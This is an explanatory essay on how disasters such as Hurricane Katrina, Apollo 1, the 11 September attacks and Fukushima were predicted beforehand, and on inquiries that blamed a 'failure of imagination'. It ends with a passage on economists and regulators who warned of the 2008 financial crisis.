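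Schleifstein recalls that before the story was written, an editor dismissed the idea as more of his "disaster porn". Schleifstein replied that the 100,000 residents without cars ought to know how little chance they had of getting out.

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met in Baton Rouge to practise for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise, and researchers at Louisiana State University designed the storm. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes winds of 120 mph, up to 20 inches of rain, and a sea that rose over the levees. The scenario's death toll was 61,290 according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal (2005), 67,000 according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's later report on Katrina, and 60,000 according to FEMA's own briefing slides.

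The last predictions were weather forecasts, and they were very good. The House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) found that by Friday night, 56 hours before landfall, the National Weather Service had predicted where the storm would come ashore to within 20 miles. On Saturday evening Max Mayfield, the director of the National Hurricane Center, called state officials along the coast and then the mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin. On Sunday the Hurricane Center forecast a storm surge of 18 to 22 feet, and up to 28 feet in places, which could overtop some levees. The local weather office warned of "human suffering incredible by modern standards".

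### How well did they match?

| | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Strong, slow-moving Category 3 (Pam) | Strong Category 3 |
| People who left beforehand | More than 1 million (Pam) | About 1.2 million |
| People left behind | 200,000 ("Washing Away"), 300,000 (Pam) | Roughly 100,000 in New Orleans |
| Way the water got in | Over the levees | Over the levees and through breaches in them |
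| Rescues | Thousands, by boat and helicopter (Pam) | Tens of thousands, by boat and helicopter |
| Deaths | Thousands ("Washing Away"), 61,290 (Pam) | 1,392 in all states |
| Return | Parts of the region uninhabitable for over a year (Pam) | Barely 100,000 of 470,000 residents back in the city after five months |

The death toll is the National Hurricane Center's 2023 revision of the long-quoted 1,833. Pam's projection was about 44 times the revised figure, although it covered only south-eastern Louisiana.

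The planners overestimated how many people would be left behind, but most of the difference between predicted and actual deaths came from how deadly they expected the flood to be for those caught in it. In the Pam scenario, 300,000 people were left behind, three times as many as actually stayed in New Orleans, and about a fifth of them (61,290) died. A 2006 Louisiana count found at least 1,100 deaths. Even if all of them had been among the 100,000 who stayed in the city, that would be about 1 in 100.

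Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran the Hurricane Pam exercise, told the U.S. Senate that its worst-case assumptions were meant to put the emergency system under stress. Tom Davis, who chaired the House committee that investigated Katrina, still called Pam "so very prescient". If no hurricane had followed, its projections would probably have looked like scaremongering.

### Over the levees or through them

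The Army Corps of Engineers had built the main defences after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965. It designed them for a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years, which it considered roughly equal to a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane. Most warnings started from the fact that a larger storm would raise the water above the levees. According to the Gateway Journalism Review, "Washing Away" added that the levees were getting lower as they settled.

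Much of the flooding in the centre of the city came from canal floodwalls that gave way before the water reached the top. The Corps' own investigation counted 50 major breaches, four of them in these floodwalls, including those along the 17th Street and London Avenue canals. At the other 46, water had poured over the top and washed away the soil that held the structure up. The investigators attributed about two-thirds of the flooding to the two kinds of breach together, so the city would still have flooded without any breaches, but much less.

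The Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Flaws* explains one of the mistakes at the 17th Street Canal. The engineers based the floodwall's design on the average strength of the soil, but a wall can slide on the weakest layer. They may have lacked expertise, because the Corps had sharply reduced its soil laboratories in the 1990s.

Who is to blame depends on whether the storm exceeded what the levees were designed to withstand. If it did, the fault may lie with Congress for not paying for higher levees, or with nobody. But if a wall fails under a load it was supposed to hold, the fault lies with those who designed, built or maintained it. The Corps accepted in June 2006 that its system had failed, but in 2008 a federal judge ruled that a 1928 law protected it from paying damages to residents who had sued over the canal failures.

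### What the president had been told

On 1 September, with much of New Orleans under water, President George W. Bush told ABC's *Good Morning America*, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." Within hours, Salon (2005) had found news reports that contradicted him, but it also raised the possibility that he was carefully distinguishing a breach from water running over the top.

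That distinction was at the centre of a dispute six months later, when the Associated Press obtained video of the officials' briefings. Los Angeles Times' *Bush Is Warned on Katrina in Video* put the president's remark alongside Mayfield's "very, very grave concern" about the levees, which Bush had heard by video link on 28 August. The AP first reported that officials had warned him the storm could breach the levees. According to CBS News' *CBSNews.com Clarifies Levees Story*, the AP issued a clarification two days later saying they had warned of water overrunning the levees. The Washington Times (2006) called the original story a "hit job".

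Mayfield's full remarks were also less definite than the famous phrase. According to The New York Sun's *Tape*, he said that models predicted minimal flooding inside the city during the hurricane, and that no model could predict with confidence whether the levees would be topped. People who know what happened next tend to remember only the grave concern, as expected from research on hindsight bias.

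Bush's defenders were therefore right about that briefing, but he had said "anybody", which was wrong. Betsy had breached levees in 1965. In 2000 the Corps wrote a plan for draining New Orleans after a hurricane, with one scenario that included "perhaps complete breaches". Over the weekend before landfall, Homeland Security analysts wrote in a report that the levees might be breached as well as overtopped, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Salon's *A hole in the president's Katrina defense* (2006) cites the *New York Times* as reporting that the department had warned the White House.

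The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006) quotes FEMA's director, Michael Brown, telling a videoconference on the day of the storm that Bush was asking about reported breaches. It uses the quote to show that the president was paying attention. It also quotes Kathleen Blanco, the governor of Louisiana, who mistakenly told the same videoconference that the levee had not been breached. The Weather Service had received a report of a breach by 9:12 that morning, about three hours before she spoke, according to an AP story in the Arizona Daily Star.

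Bush later gave a different explanation, saying he had been referring to the relief people felt when the storm had passed and the city seemed to have "dodged a bullet" (press transcript copied on the blog *look ma no hands*, 2005). That relief was real, but it doesn't explain why he said nobody had anticipated a breach.

Whether water came over the levees or through broken floodwalls made little difference to the people planning rescues. Either would have flooded a city where tens of thousands of people had no way to leave, and detailed warnings of this had existed for years. Those warnings did not account for the walls being weaker than their builders believed.

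### From natural disaster to government failure

In the same interview, Bush contrasted Katrina with the attacks of 11 September 2001. "Nine-eleven was a manmade attack, this was a natural disaster," he said, according to ABC News' *Bush Says Focus Must Be on People* (2005). By then, television was showing thousands of people stranded without enough food or water at the city's Superdome stadium and convention centre, and viewers asked why the government could not reach people whom reporters could.

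The predictions led people to accuse officials over the slow response, which might have been excusable if nobody had foreseen such a disaster. On 2 September, the Los Angeles Times' *A warning sent but left unheeded* described the newspaper series "Washing Away" as a warning that officials had ignored. A week later, reporters described Hurricane Pam, an exercise in which officials had planned for a hurricane that killed tens of thousands of people. FEMA director Michael Brown resigned on 12 September, and the next day President Bush took responsibility for the federal government's failures.

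The public was less united than this suggests. In a CNN/*USA Today*/Gallup poll on 5 and 6 September, 38 per cent said nobody was really to blame for the problems in New Orleans, while 25 per cent blamed state and local officials, 18 per cent federal agencies and 13 per cent Bush. But in a Pew Research Center poll that week, 67 per cent said Bush could have done more to speed up relief. Many people evidently thought he had done badly but did not consider him the most to blame.

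Opinions differed much more sharply by race. In the Pew poll, two-thirds of Black Americans thought the government would have acted faster if most of the victims had been white, while 17 per cent of white Americans agreed and 77 per cent disagreed. Seventy-one per cent of Black respondents said the disaster showed that racial inequality was still a major problem, but 56 per cent of white respondents did not think this was an important lesson.

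Everyone in these polls had access to the same predictions, so the predictions can't explain the divide. Experience explains it better. In 1927 officials had dynamited a levee below New Orleans to protect the city, flooding poorer parishes. After Katrina, some Black residents suspected that someone had blown up the levees again, and a few told Congress they had heard explosions. The engineers found no sign of explosives. Official exercises can attract similar suspicion, but this suspicion came from what the authorities had done in 1927, not from the Hurricane Pam exercise.

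Mississippi offers a rough comparison, because its coast had no famous newspaper series and no Pam. Katrina's surge reached 34 feet there and destroyed whole towns, killing at least 230 people in the state. The House committee reported that Mississippians felt slighted because they got less national attention. But Mississippi also had fewer deaths, no collapsed floodwalls and no stadium full of stranded people. Those differences probably did more than the predictions to make New Orleans the symbol of government failure. The early polls support this, because people were already criticising the response before most of them could have heard of Pam.

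The predictions weakened the officials' excuses. Blanco told the House committee, "We would not be here today if the levees had not failed." This moved attention from her state's response to the federal engineers. The committee answered that the crisis was "not only predictable, it was predicted", and that blaming the levees wasn't enough because government had failed in many other ways after they broke.

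### Why Pam's lessons were unfinished

Louisiana first wanted a plan after Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998. The state asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no response. In 2001 FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information, but the work moved in "starts and stops" while the agency shifted staff to homeland security and argued with the state over what the project should cover. In November 2003 a deputy national security adviser flew to New Orleans for a briefing on the danger and reported back to the White House. Brown later said he was almost sure that the Pam report itself never reached the White House, but the adviser had already told officials there about the danger.

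The planners received the money in 2004 and had to spend it by 30 September. Emergency planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these had only about six weeks to prepare, so they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from its results. FEMA thought the proposal too expensive, so the state dropped six of the fourteen topics, including evacuation before landfall, which other plans already covered. The planners therefore assumed that 300,000 people would not have left before the flood. The House committee asked whether a plan that accepted this, and 60,000 deaths, was acceptable.

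The planners postponed a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1 per cent of the more than $1.5 million it had committed to the project by the following August. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered covering the shortfall itself.

Transport was the worst gap in the planning. Participants at a workshop in late July 2005 agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a storm. They rated their transport planning as less than 10 per cent done. The city's emergency chief said he had reserved buses but did not have the drivers. IEM sent FEMA a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before landfall.

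Officials also disagreed about what the Pam documents committed them to. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, regarded them as a contract under which FEMA would bring supplies within two or three days. He said substantial help took 11 days to arrive. Beriwal described the same plan as a "bridging document" that state and local officials were supposed to turn into detailed plans. Scott Wells, a FEMA official, complained that the state had not done most of its share.

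The Hurricane Pam exercise did help Louisiana improve its plan for reversing inbound motorway lanes, and about 1.2 million people got away in the 48 hours before landfall. Rescue crews also followed Pam's method of carrying people by boat or helicopter to the nearest dry ground, from where others would take them to medical stations and shelters. The boat and helicopter rescues saved thousands, but too few vehicles were available to take people onward, and many survivors spent days on patches of dry road without food or water.

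Even a finished plan would have depended on officials acting in time. The House committee criticised Blanco and Nagin for ordering a mandatory evacuation only 19 hours before landfall, and Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, for not activating the government's procedure for catastrophes. It called Katrina mainly a "failure of initiative", unlike the failure of imagination that an earlier commission had found behind the attacks of 2001. The Senate committee listed unheeded long-term warnings first among its four main causes, and blamed city, state and federal government. American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reported that Senator Joseph Lieberman summed up the finding as "a nation forewarned and still unprepared".

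### The 2006 law and the new levees

The senators wanted to replace FEMA with a new agency. Congress instead kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security and strengthened it through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. The Act returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA and barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from taking its functions away. FEMA's head must now have emergency management experience, which Brown had mostly lacked when he joined the agency.

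The Act also let FEMA send help before a state asks for it. Officials had put the same idea in Pam's draft plan before Katrina. An AP report carried by CBS News quotes the plan's passage about moving supplies and teams "before they are requested". But the sight of agencies waiting for requests while people went hungry would have been a strong argument for reform even without Pam, much as the Exxon Valdez spill was without a film.

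Louisiana voters merged the many local levee boards around New Orleans into two regional authorities in 2006. The House committee had found that the old boards disagreed with one another and left gaps in maintenance. The Corps then spent about $14.5 billion on stronger levees and floodwalls, a nearly two-mile barrier against surges from the east, and gates that keep the sea out of the canals whose walls had collapsed. The system held when Hurricane Ida, a Category 4 storm, struck Louisiana in 2021.

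Neither "Washing Away" nor Pam had brought in money on that scale. Congress paid for the first system after Betsy flooded the city and for the second after Katrina did. The new system is designed for a surge with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. The old standard was nominally higher, at once in 200 to 300 years, but engineers now use better storm data and stricter rules for soil. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one surge larger than the new system is designed for is still about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99^30). The ground is also still sinking, and in 2019 the Corps warned that without further work, the levees could fall below the new standard as early as 2023.

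## Why do inquiries find a failure of imagination when warnings existed?

The House committee on Katrina blamed a failure of initiative because so many people had predicted the flood. Other inquiries have blamed a *failure of imagination*, a term that covers two different faults. An organisation may never have thought of the kind of event that occurred, or its staff may have thought of it but not taken it seriously or acted on it. Somebody had thought of the danger beforehand in most of the disasters that inquiries explain this way.

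### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. A fire, probably started by an electrical arc, broke out and lasted about 25 seconds. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died from breathing toxic gases.

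The familiar exchange about a "failure of imagination" comes from a 1998 television drama, *From the Earth to the Moon*. According to IMDb's quotations page, a senator asks the astronaut Frank Borman what caused the Apollo 1 fire, and he answers, "A failure of imagination." People often trace the phrase to the real Borman, who served on the board that investigated the fire. In the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967), he said that none of the astronauts had given "serious concern to a fire in a spacecraft", then explained that he meant a fire during a test on the ground.

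Borman and his colleagues had thought hard about fire in orbit. Before the earlier Gemini 7 flight, they studied how to put one out, and they knew of oxygen fires at a naval air station and an Air Force base. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, John Charles counts at least seven oxygen-related fires at American test facilities that could have served as warnings. When Borman told the congressmen that a fire mattered more 180 miles up than on a launch pad, one replied, "Unless you are locked in, Colonel," and Borman agreed.

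NASA's rules reinforced this mistake. According to testimony in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), officials classed a launch-pad test as hazardous if the spacecraft contained certain fuels, and this spacecraft contained none of them. They had classed vacuum-chamber tests of the same spacecraft as hazardous because of the chamber. No fire or medical team stood by on 27 January, and most of the gas masks on the pad were for fuel fumes, not smoke.

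They also drew false confidence from experience. The spacecraft had spent 62 hours filled with pure oxygen without trouble, much as Atlantic liners had a good safety record before the Titanic. J. Leland Atwood, president of the company that built the spacecraft, said in Time that pad testing had seemed "almost mundane and routine". When a senator at a U.S. Senate hearing suggested that this amounted to negligence, Borman replied, "I guess you could call it negligence."

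NASA also had a warning about the contractor. General Sam Phillips, who ran the Apollo programme, had led a review that found serious management problems at Atwood's company, North American Aviation. Senator Walter Mondale forced the agency to disclose it. In *When Senator Walter Mondale went to the Moon*, a 1999 interview published by The Space Review, Mondale recalled that people had also expressed concern about pure oxygen. But according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, the Senate committee eventually accepted testimony that the problems Phillips found had not led to the accident. A report of late deliveries and poor management was a reason to watch the contractor closely, but it would not have led a safety officer to send for a fire crew.

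### The four failures of 11 September

The bipartisan 9/11 Commission, which investigated the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001, made the phrase "failure of imagination" famous. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, lists four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the commissioners meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Leaders did not grasp how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon | A week before the attacks, an adviser's note urged the White House to picture "hundreds" of dead, not thousands |
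| Policy | The government's response was too small for the danger | Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated for the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000 |
| Capabilities | Agencies relied on Cold War institutions and methods | Air defence planners considered hijacked aircraft only if they came from overseas |
| Management | Agencies did not pool what they knew | In March 2000 a cable reported that a future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles, but the CIA apparently never told the FBI |

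The 9/11 Commission's executive summary called the failure of imagination the most important of the four failures it identified. The commissioners meant mainly that officials had not grasped the scale of the threat. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, and officials disagreed about whether the group was a new kind of danger or a worse version of an old one. The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned Osama bin Laden in three sentences and did not name his organisation. The failures of imagination and policy were connected, because invading Afghanistan seemed out of proportion to the threat as officials understood it.

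The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, as later saying that most commissioners thought the attack would have been prevented if the FBI, the CIA and the other intelligence agencies had been talking to one another. That would make management, rather than imagination, the decisive failure. According to the Commission's more cautious report, putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would probably not have been enough to stop the plot, because al-Qaeda replaced operatives who could not get into the country.

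### What people had already imagined

Several people had predicted that terrorists would use an airliner as a missile, though Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said in 2002 that she didn't think anybody could have. In December 1994 Algerian militants seized an Air France airliner, and French commandos stormed it at Marseille. The 9/11 Commission thought the hijackers had most likely meant to blow it up over Paris, but might have planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In early 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters.

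In Tom Clancy's thriller *Debt of Honor*, also published in 1994, a Japanese airline pilot crashes a jumbo jet into the Capitol, killing the president and most of Congress. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House under Clinton and Bush, told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger from aircraft more to Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. Clarke was describing only his own thinking, but his account is unusually direct evidence that fiction can prime an official.

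Clarke did act on the idea in 1998, when he ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to shoot, and there was no procedure for getting it. The exercise ended without a solution. Clarke did not, or could not, press the government to strengthen airliners against hijackers or fix the gaps in its air defences.

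Other officials considered the idea and put it aside. Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options. They judged it unlikely because they wrongly assumed that the hijackers would want to stay alive to bargain for the release of prisoners.

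The best-known warning is President Bush's intelligence briefing of 6 August 2001, headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity that might be preparation for hijackings, but gave no date and did not suggest that anyone would fly an aircraft into a building. It also gave Bush reason to think that somebody was dealing with the threat, because it said the FBI was conducting 70 full investigations related to al-Qaeda. He told the Commission he had found this heartening. The CIA had repeated the figure without checking what it meant.

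### From an idea to a defence

An idea belongs to one person, who may mention it in a meeting and then move to another job. An institution acts on it only if someone has the task of developing it, other people know what to look for, and someone can order a change. The commissioners therefore wanted the government to make imagination routine, or even to bureaucratise it. They pointed out that intelligence agencies had worked out how to do this after Pearl Harbor, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind, in four steps:

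1. Work out how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous kinds.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Build defences against the attack, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The commissioners then applied the steps to aircraft. An analyst who took the terrorists' point of view would soon have seen that they needed someone willing to die who could fly a large jet, so the sign to look for would have been extremists taking flying lessons. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists training at flight schools in Arizona, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at another school. Officials briefed the head of the CIA on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the news had no effect because nobody had told the agencies to look for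 that sign. A serious study could also have led to stronger cockpit doors and different crew training. The commissioners concluded that the methods developed since Pearl Harbor "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

This argument is persuasive about flying lessons, but the commissioners already knew which plot to analyse. In 2001, analysts would have had to repeat the process for truck bombs, boats, poisons and much else. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for this kind of long-range analysis only in July 2001 and struggled to find about ten people for it. The branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

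Organisations also resist advice to change. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart explains the September 11 attacks as a failure of the CIA and the FBI to adapt after the Cold War. Studies in the decade before the attacks made 340 recommendations for intelligence reform, and she found that officials had fully carried out only 35 of them, a problem that more imaginative analysts would not have solved.

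The reforms that followed the Commission's report did not entirely solve the problem. On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off a device on an aircraft approaching Detroit. By then, security officials could imagine an attack on an airliner. The government had also created the National Counterterrorism Center to bring such information together. The House Intelligence Committee recounts that the center and the CIA already held relevant intelligence on Abdulmutallab but had not searched all their databases. President Barack Obama called it a failure to "integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had".

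People now also use "failure of imagination" for this kind of fault. Gizmodo quotes Benjamin Buchanan, a professor of international studies, who used the phrase in testimony to the same committee to describe the government's inability to "connect information scattered across institutional seams" before the attacks. The Commission would have called that a management failure. When the committee approved its review in August 2026, its chairman, Rick Crawford, warned against repeating the failure of imagination and named artificial intelligence among the new threats, in remarks published by the House Intelligence Committee.

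Routine exercises in imagination also have to include the possibility that a threat does not exist. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that an American inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that "groupthink" had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. Analysts trained to picture every possible attack could easily make that error more often.

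### "Beyond assumptions"

Japan had a similar argument after the Fukushima disaster. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its emergency power, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), described the wave as *soteigai*, or "beyond assumptions". But in 2008 TEPCO's own staff had used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which was designed for about 6. Managers responded by asking for further study. The 2011 flood reached roughly 15 metres in places.

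The government's investigation committee, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, distinguished two meanings of the phrase. An event may be beyond what the best science can predict, or outside a limit that planners chose because they can't prepare for everything. The committee put the tsunami in the second group. A separate commission appointed by Japan's parliament was harsher in July 2012, calling the accident "profoundly manmade" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

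On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting on her question and replied by letter in July 2009. It acknowledged that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its exact form, timing or ferocity. It concluded that the main cause was "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

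The word "collective" is important because the letter describes people who mostly seemed to be doing their own jobs well, while nobody was responsible for the whole system. The 9/11 commissioners had similarly compared the American agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests without a doctor in charge of the patient. In both cases, many people could have had the right thought without anyone being responsible for acting on it.

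The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found a narrower fault, which was that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its 2011 plan was for influenza, although the SARS and MERS outbreaks had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Officials had imagined a pandemic in detail, just as NASA had imagined a fire, but planning for influenza seems to have drawn attention away from similar threats. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, recommended bringing in outsiders, known as red teams, to challenge official assumptions. The 9/11 Commission had criticised the CIA's counter-terrorism analysts for lacking the same kind of challenge.

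### Excuse or honest finding?

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study how managers make decisions, think that blaming a failure of imagination excuses leaders too easily. *Predictable Surprises* (2004) describes disasters that surprise leaders who already had all the information they needed to anticipate them. The leaders know that a problem exists and is getting worse. But fixing it would cost money now, while the benefit is uncertain and might never be visible, and a small group often gains from leaving things alone. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are one of their main cases. Government auditors had reported weaknesses in airport security for years, and airlines had resisted paying for improvements. On this view, the attacks were a predictable surprise whether or not anyone foresaw that particular plot.

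Members of an inquiry may also find it easier to agree on a failure of imagination. The 9/11 Commission had five Republican and five Democratic members and published a unanimous report less than four months before a presidential election. A failure of imagination could apply to both the Clinton and Bush administrations without ending anyone's career. This does not prove that the members chose the phrase for political reasons, and they also detailed many specific lapses. Other inquiries have been blunter. *An Analysis of Failure* (Jensen, 2016) quotes the 1946 congressional report on Pearl Harbor, which condemned "complacency and procrastination". After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators blamed familiar management failures rather than an unknown hazard of space, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

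Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) offers the best defence of the officials. The United States was reading secret Japanese messages in 1941 and expected an attack, most likely in South-East Asia. Some messages pointed to Hawaii, but they were mixed with many that pointed elsewhere. The 9/11 commissioners quoted her observation, an early description of hindsight bias, that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Clarke similarly thought that in 2001 a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens, perhaps hundreds, of thousands of threat reports.

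Wohlstetter's argument is strongest for warnings about when and where an enemy will strike, and weaker for lasting vulnerabilities such as a flimsy cockpit door or a generator in a low-lying basement. These are dangerous whichever report turns out to be true, and an inspector can find them without separating signal from noise.

### Three questions to ask about a warning

One can judge whether a failure of imagination is a fair finding by asking whether the warning was specific, whether it reached someone with the authority to act, and whether an affordable response existed. A specific warning doesn't need a date, but it should identify the danger or weakness clearly enough for someone to know what to change. The table applies these questions to some of the warnings described so far.

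| Warning | Specific? | Reached someone with authority? | Affordable response? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen fires before Apollo 1 | Partly: fires in other chambers | Yes | Yes: a fire crew, less flammable material | Imagination |
| Briefing of 6 August 2001 | No | Yes, the president | Unclear from the briefing alone | Analysis |
| Suicide hijackings, 1994 to 1999 | Yes on method, no on plot | Partly: Clarke and FAA analysts | Yes: stronger cockpit doors | Policy and management |
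| Davis-Besse memo before Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes, at the supplier, but not the operators | Yes: new instructions | Management |
| TEPCO's tsunami calculation, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes: watertight rooms, generators on higher ground | A decision to wait |

Apollo 1 comes closest to a true failure of imagination, since the people in charge knew the separate factors behind the disaster but never considered them together for a test on the ground. Even there, no one would have needed to imagine the fire if a rule had classed any test in pure oxygen as hazardous.

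Whether a response is affordable depends on how many warnings it would cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency receives 1,000 equally believable warnings, one of which is true and would cause $10 billion of damage. Investigating and guarding against each one separately costs $20 million:

1,000 × $20 million = $20 billion

That is twice the possible loss, so the agency could reasonably decide against it. But if a single measure costs $1 billion and has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the attack, whichever warning is true, its expected saving is 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 billion. The agency should pay for it even without knowing which warning to believe. Stronger cockpit doors are such a measure, because they help against both hijackers who want hostages and hijackers who want to die.

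Anyone applying these questions should use only documents written before the disaster, and should count similar warnings that no disaster followed. Even then, people can disagree about how believable a warning was. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to protect the plant from the tsunami. In 2025 a higher court reversed the ruling because it did not think the earthquake forecast had given the executives enough reason to expect such a wave.

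## What happened to those who had warned of the 2008 financial crisis?

Many people had foreseen a financial crisis, as the British Academy told the Queen, and a few became famous for it. American house prices began to fall in 2006, and growing numbers of homeowners stopped repaying their mortgages. Banks around the world held bonds that depended on those repayments, and other firms had sold insurance on the bonds. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which could not honour the guarantees it had sold. The people best known for their warnings had each described part of this two to ten years earlier.

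### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

Brooksley Born, a Washington lawyer, became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small US regulator, in 1996. She was worried about over-the-counter derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and which two parties agree privately instead of trading on an exchange. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), she gave senators the example of a swap, in which a firm with variable-rate debt protects itself against rising rates by agreeing to pay another party a fixed rate and receive a variable one. On an exchange, a clearing house would stand between the two parties and bear the loss if either failed, but in a private swap the firm bears that risk itself.

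On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), in which it asked whether the market for these contracts needed new rules. It proposed none and wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind". Within hours, according to Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* (2009), three officials with more power condemned the document: Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, and Securities and Exchange Commission chair Arthur Levitt.

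Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, put their case in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. He argued that most traders were sophisticated institutions able to protect themselves, and that anyone who wanted more regulation had to show the need for it. Born's admirers tend to leave out his legal argument. If swaps counted as futures contracts, he said, an existing law would make some of them illegal and unenforceable, so even asking the question could unsettle firms that had already signed them. Born replied that nobody had produced evidence of any disruption.

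In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), testified that the fund's capital had fallen below $1 billion while it held derivatives with a face value of about $1.25 trillion (CFTC, 1998). No regulator had known the size of its private positions, because nobody had to report them. Earlier that year James Leach, the chairman of the House banking committee, had scolded Born for not compromising, according to InvestmentNews. After the near-collapse he told her she was welcome to claim some vindication, but she declined.

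Events supported Born's warning within five months, but in October 1998 Congress barred the CFTC from making new swaps rules until the end of March 1999. Born left office in 1999. In December 2000 Congress exempted most of the swaps market from regulation with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which Summers, by then Treasury Secretary, had praised in *Testimony of Lawrence H. Summers on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act* (2000).

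### Warnings during the boom

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Wyoming. The theme that year was Alan Greenspan's legacy. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) argued that changes in finance might have left economies more exposed to turmoil. Managers earned bonuses for good annual returns, so they gained by selling insurance against rare disasters. Until a disaster came, the premiums looked like the result of skill. If banks then could not tell who had taken the losses, they might stop lending to one another.

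Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve responded to Rajan's paper by defending what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", a belief in the benefits of private interest and new technology in a stable economy (Kohn 2005, *Jackson Hole Conference*). Summers objected to the paper's "slightly Luddite premise" (quoted in Walker, *Raghuram Rajan*). One of Rajan's predecessors at the IMF, however, said he liked the paper (Kansas City Fed 2005, *General Discussion*).

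Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who had helped create the main index of American house prices, warned in the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance* that further rises in house and share prices could lead to large falls and possibly a worldwide recession. He thought this was a serious risk but not inevitable. Shiller had sat on an advisory panel at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until 2004. He admitted in a November 2008 *New York Times* column that he had raised his worries there only gently, because he felt vulnerable expressing such unusual views.

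On 7 September 2006, Nouriel Roubini of New York University told economists at the IMF that a housing bust would bring a deep recession, and that mortgage defaults could spread through the financial system and destroy large institutions. According to a *New York Times Magazine* profile of August 2008, the moderator joked that people might need a stiff drink, and another economist pointed out that Roubini had used no mathematical model. The IMF economist who had invited him recalled that Roubini sounded like a madman in 2006 and like a prophet when he came back in 2007.

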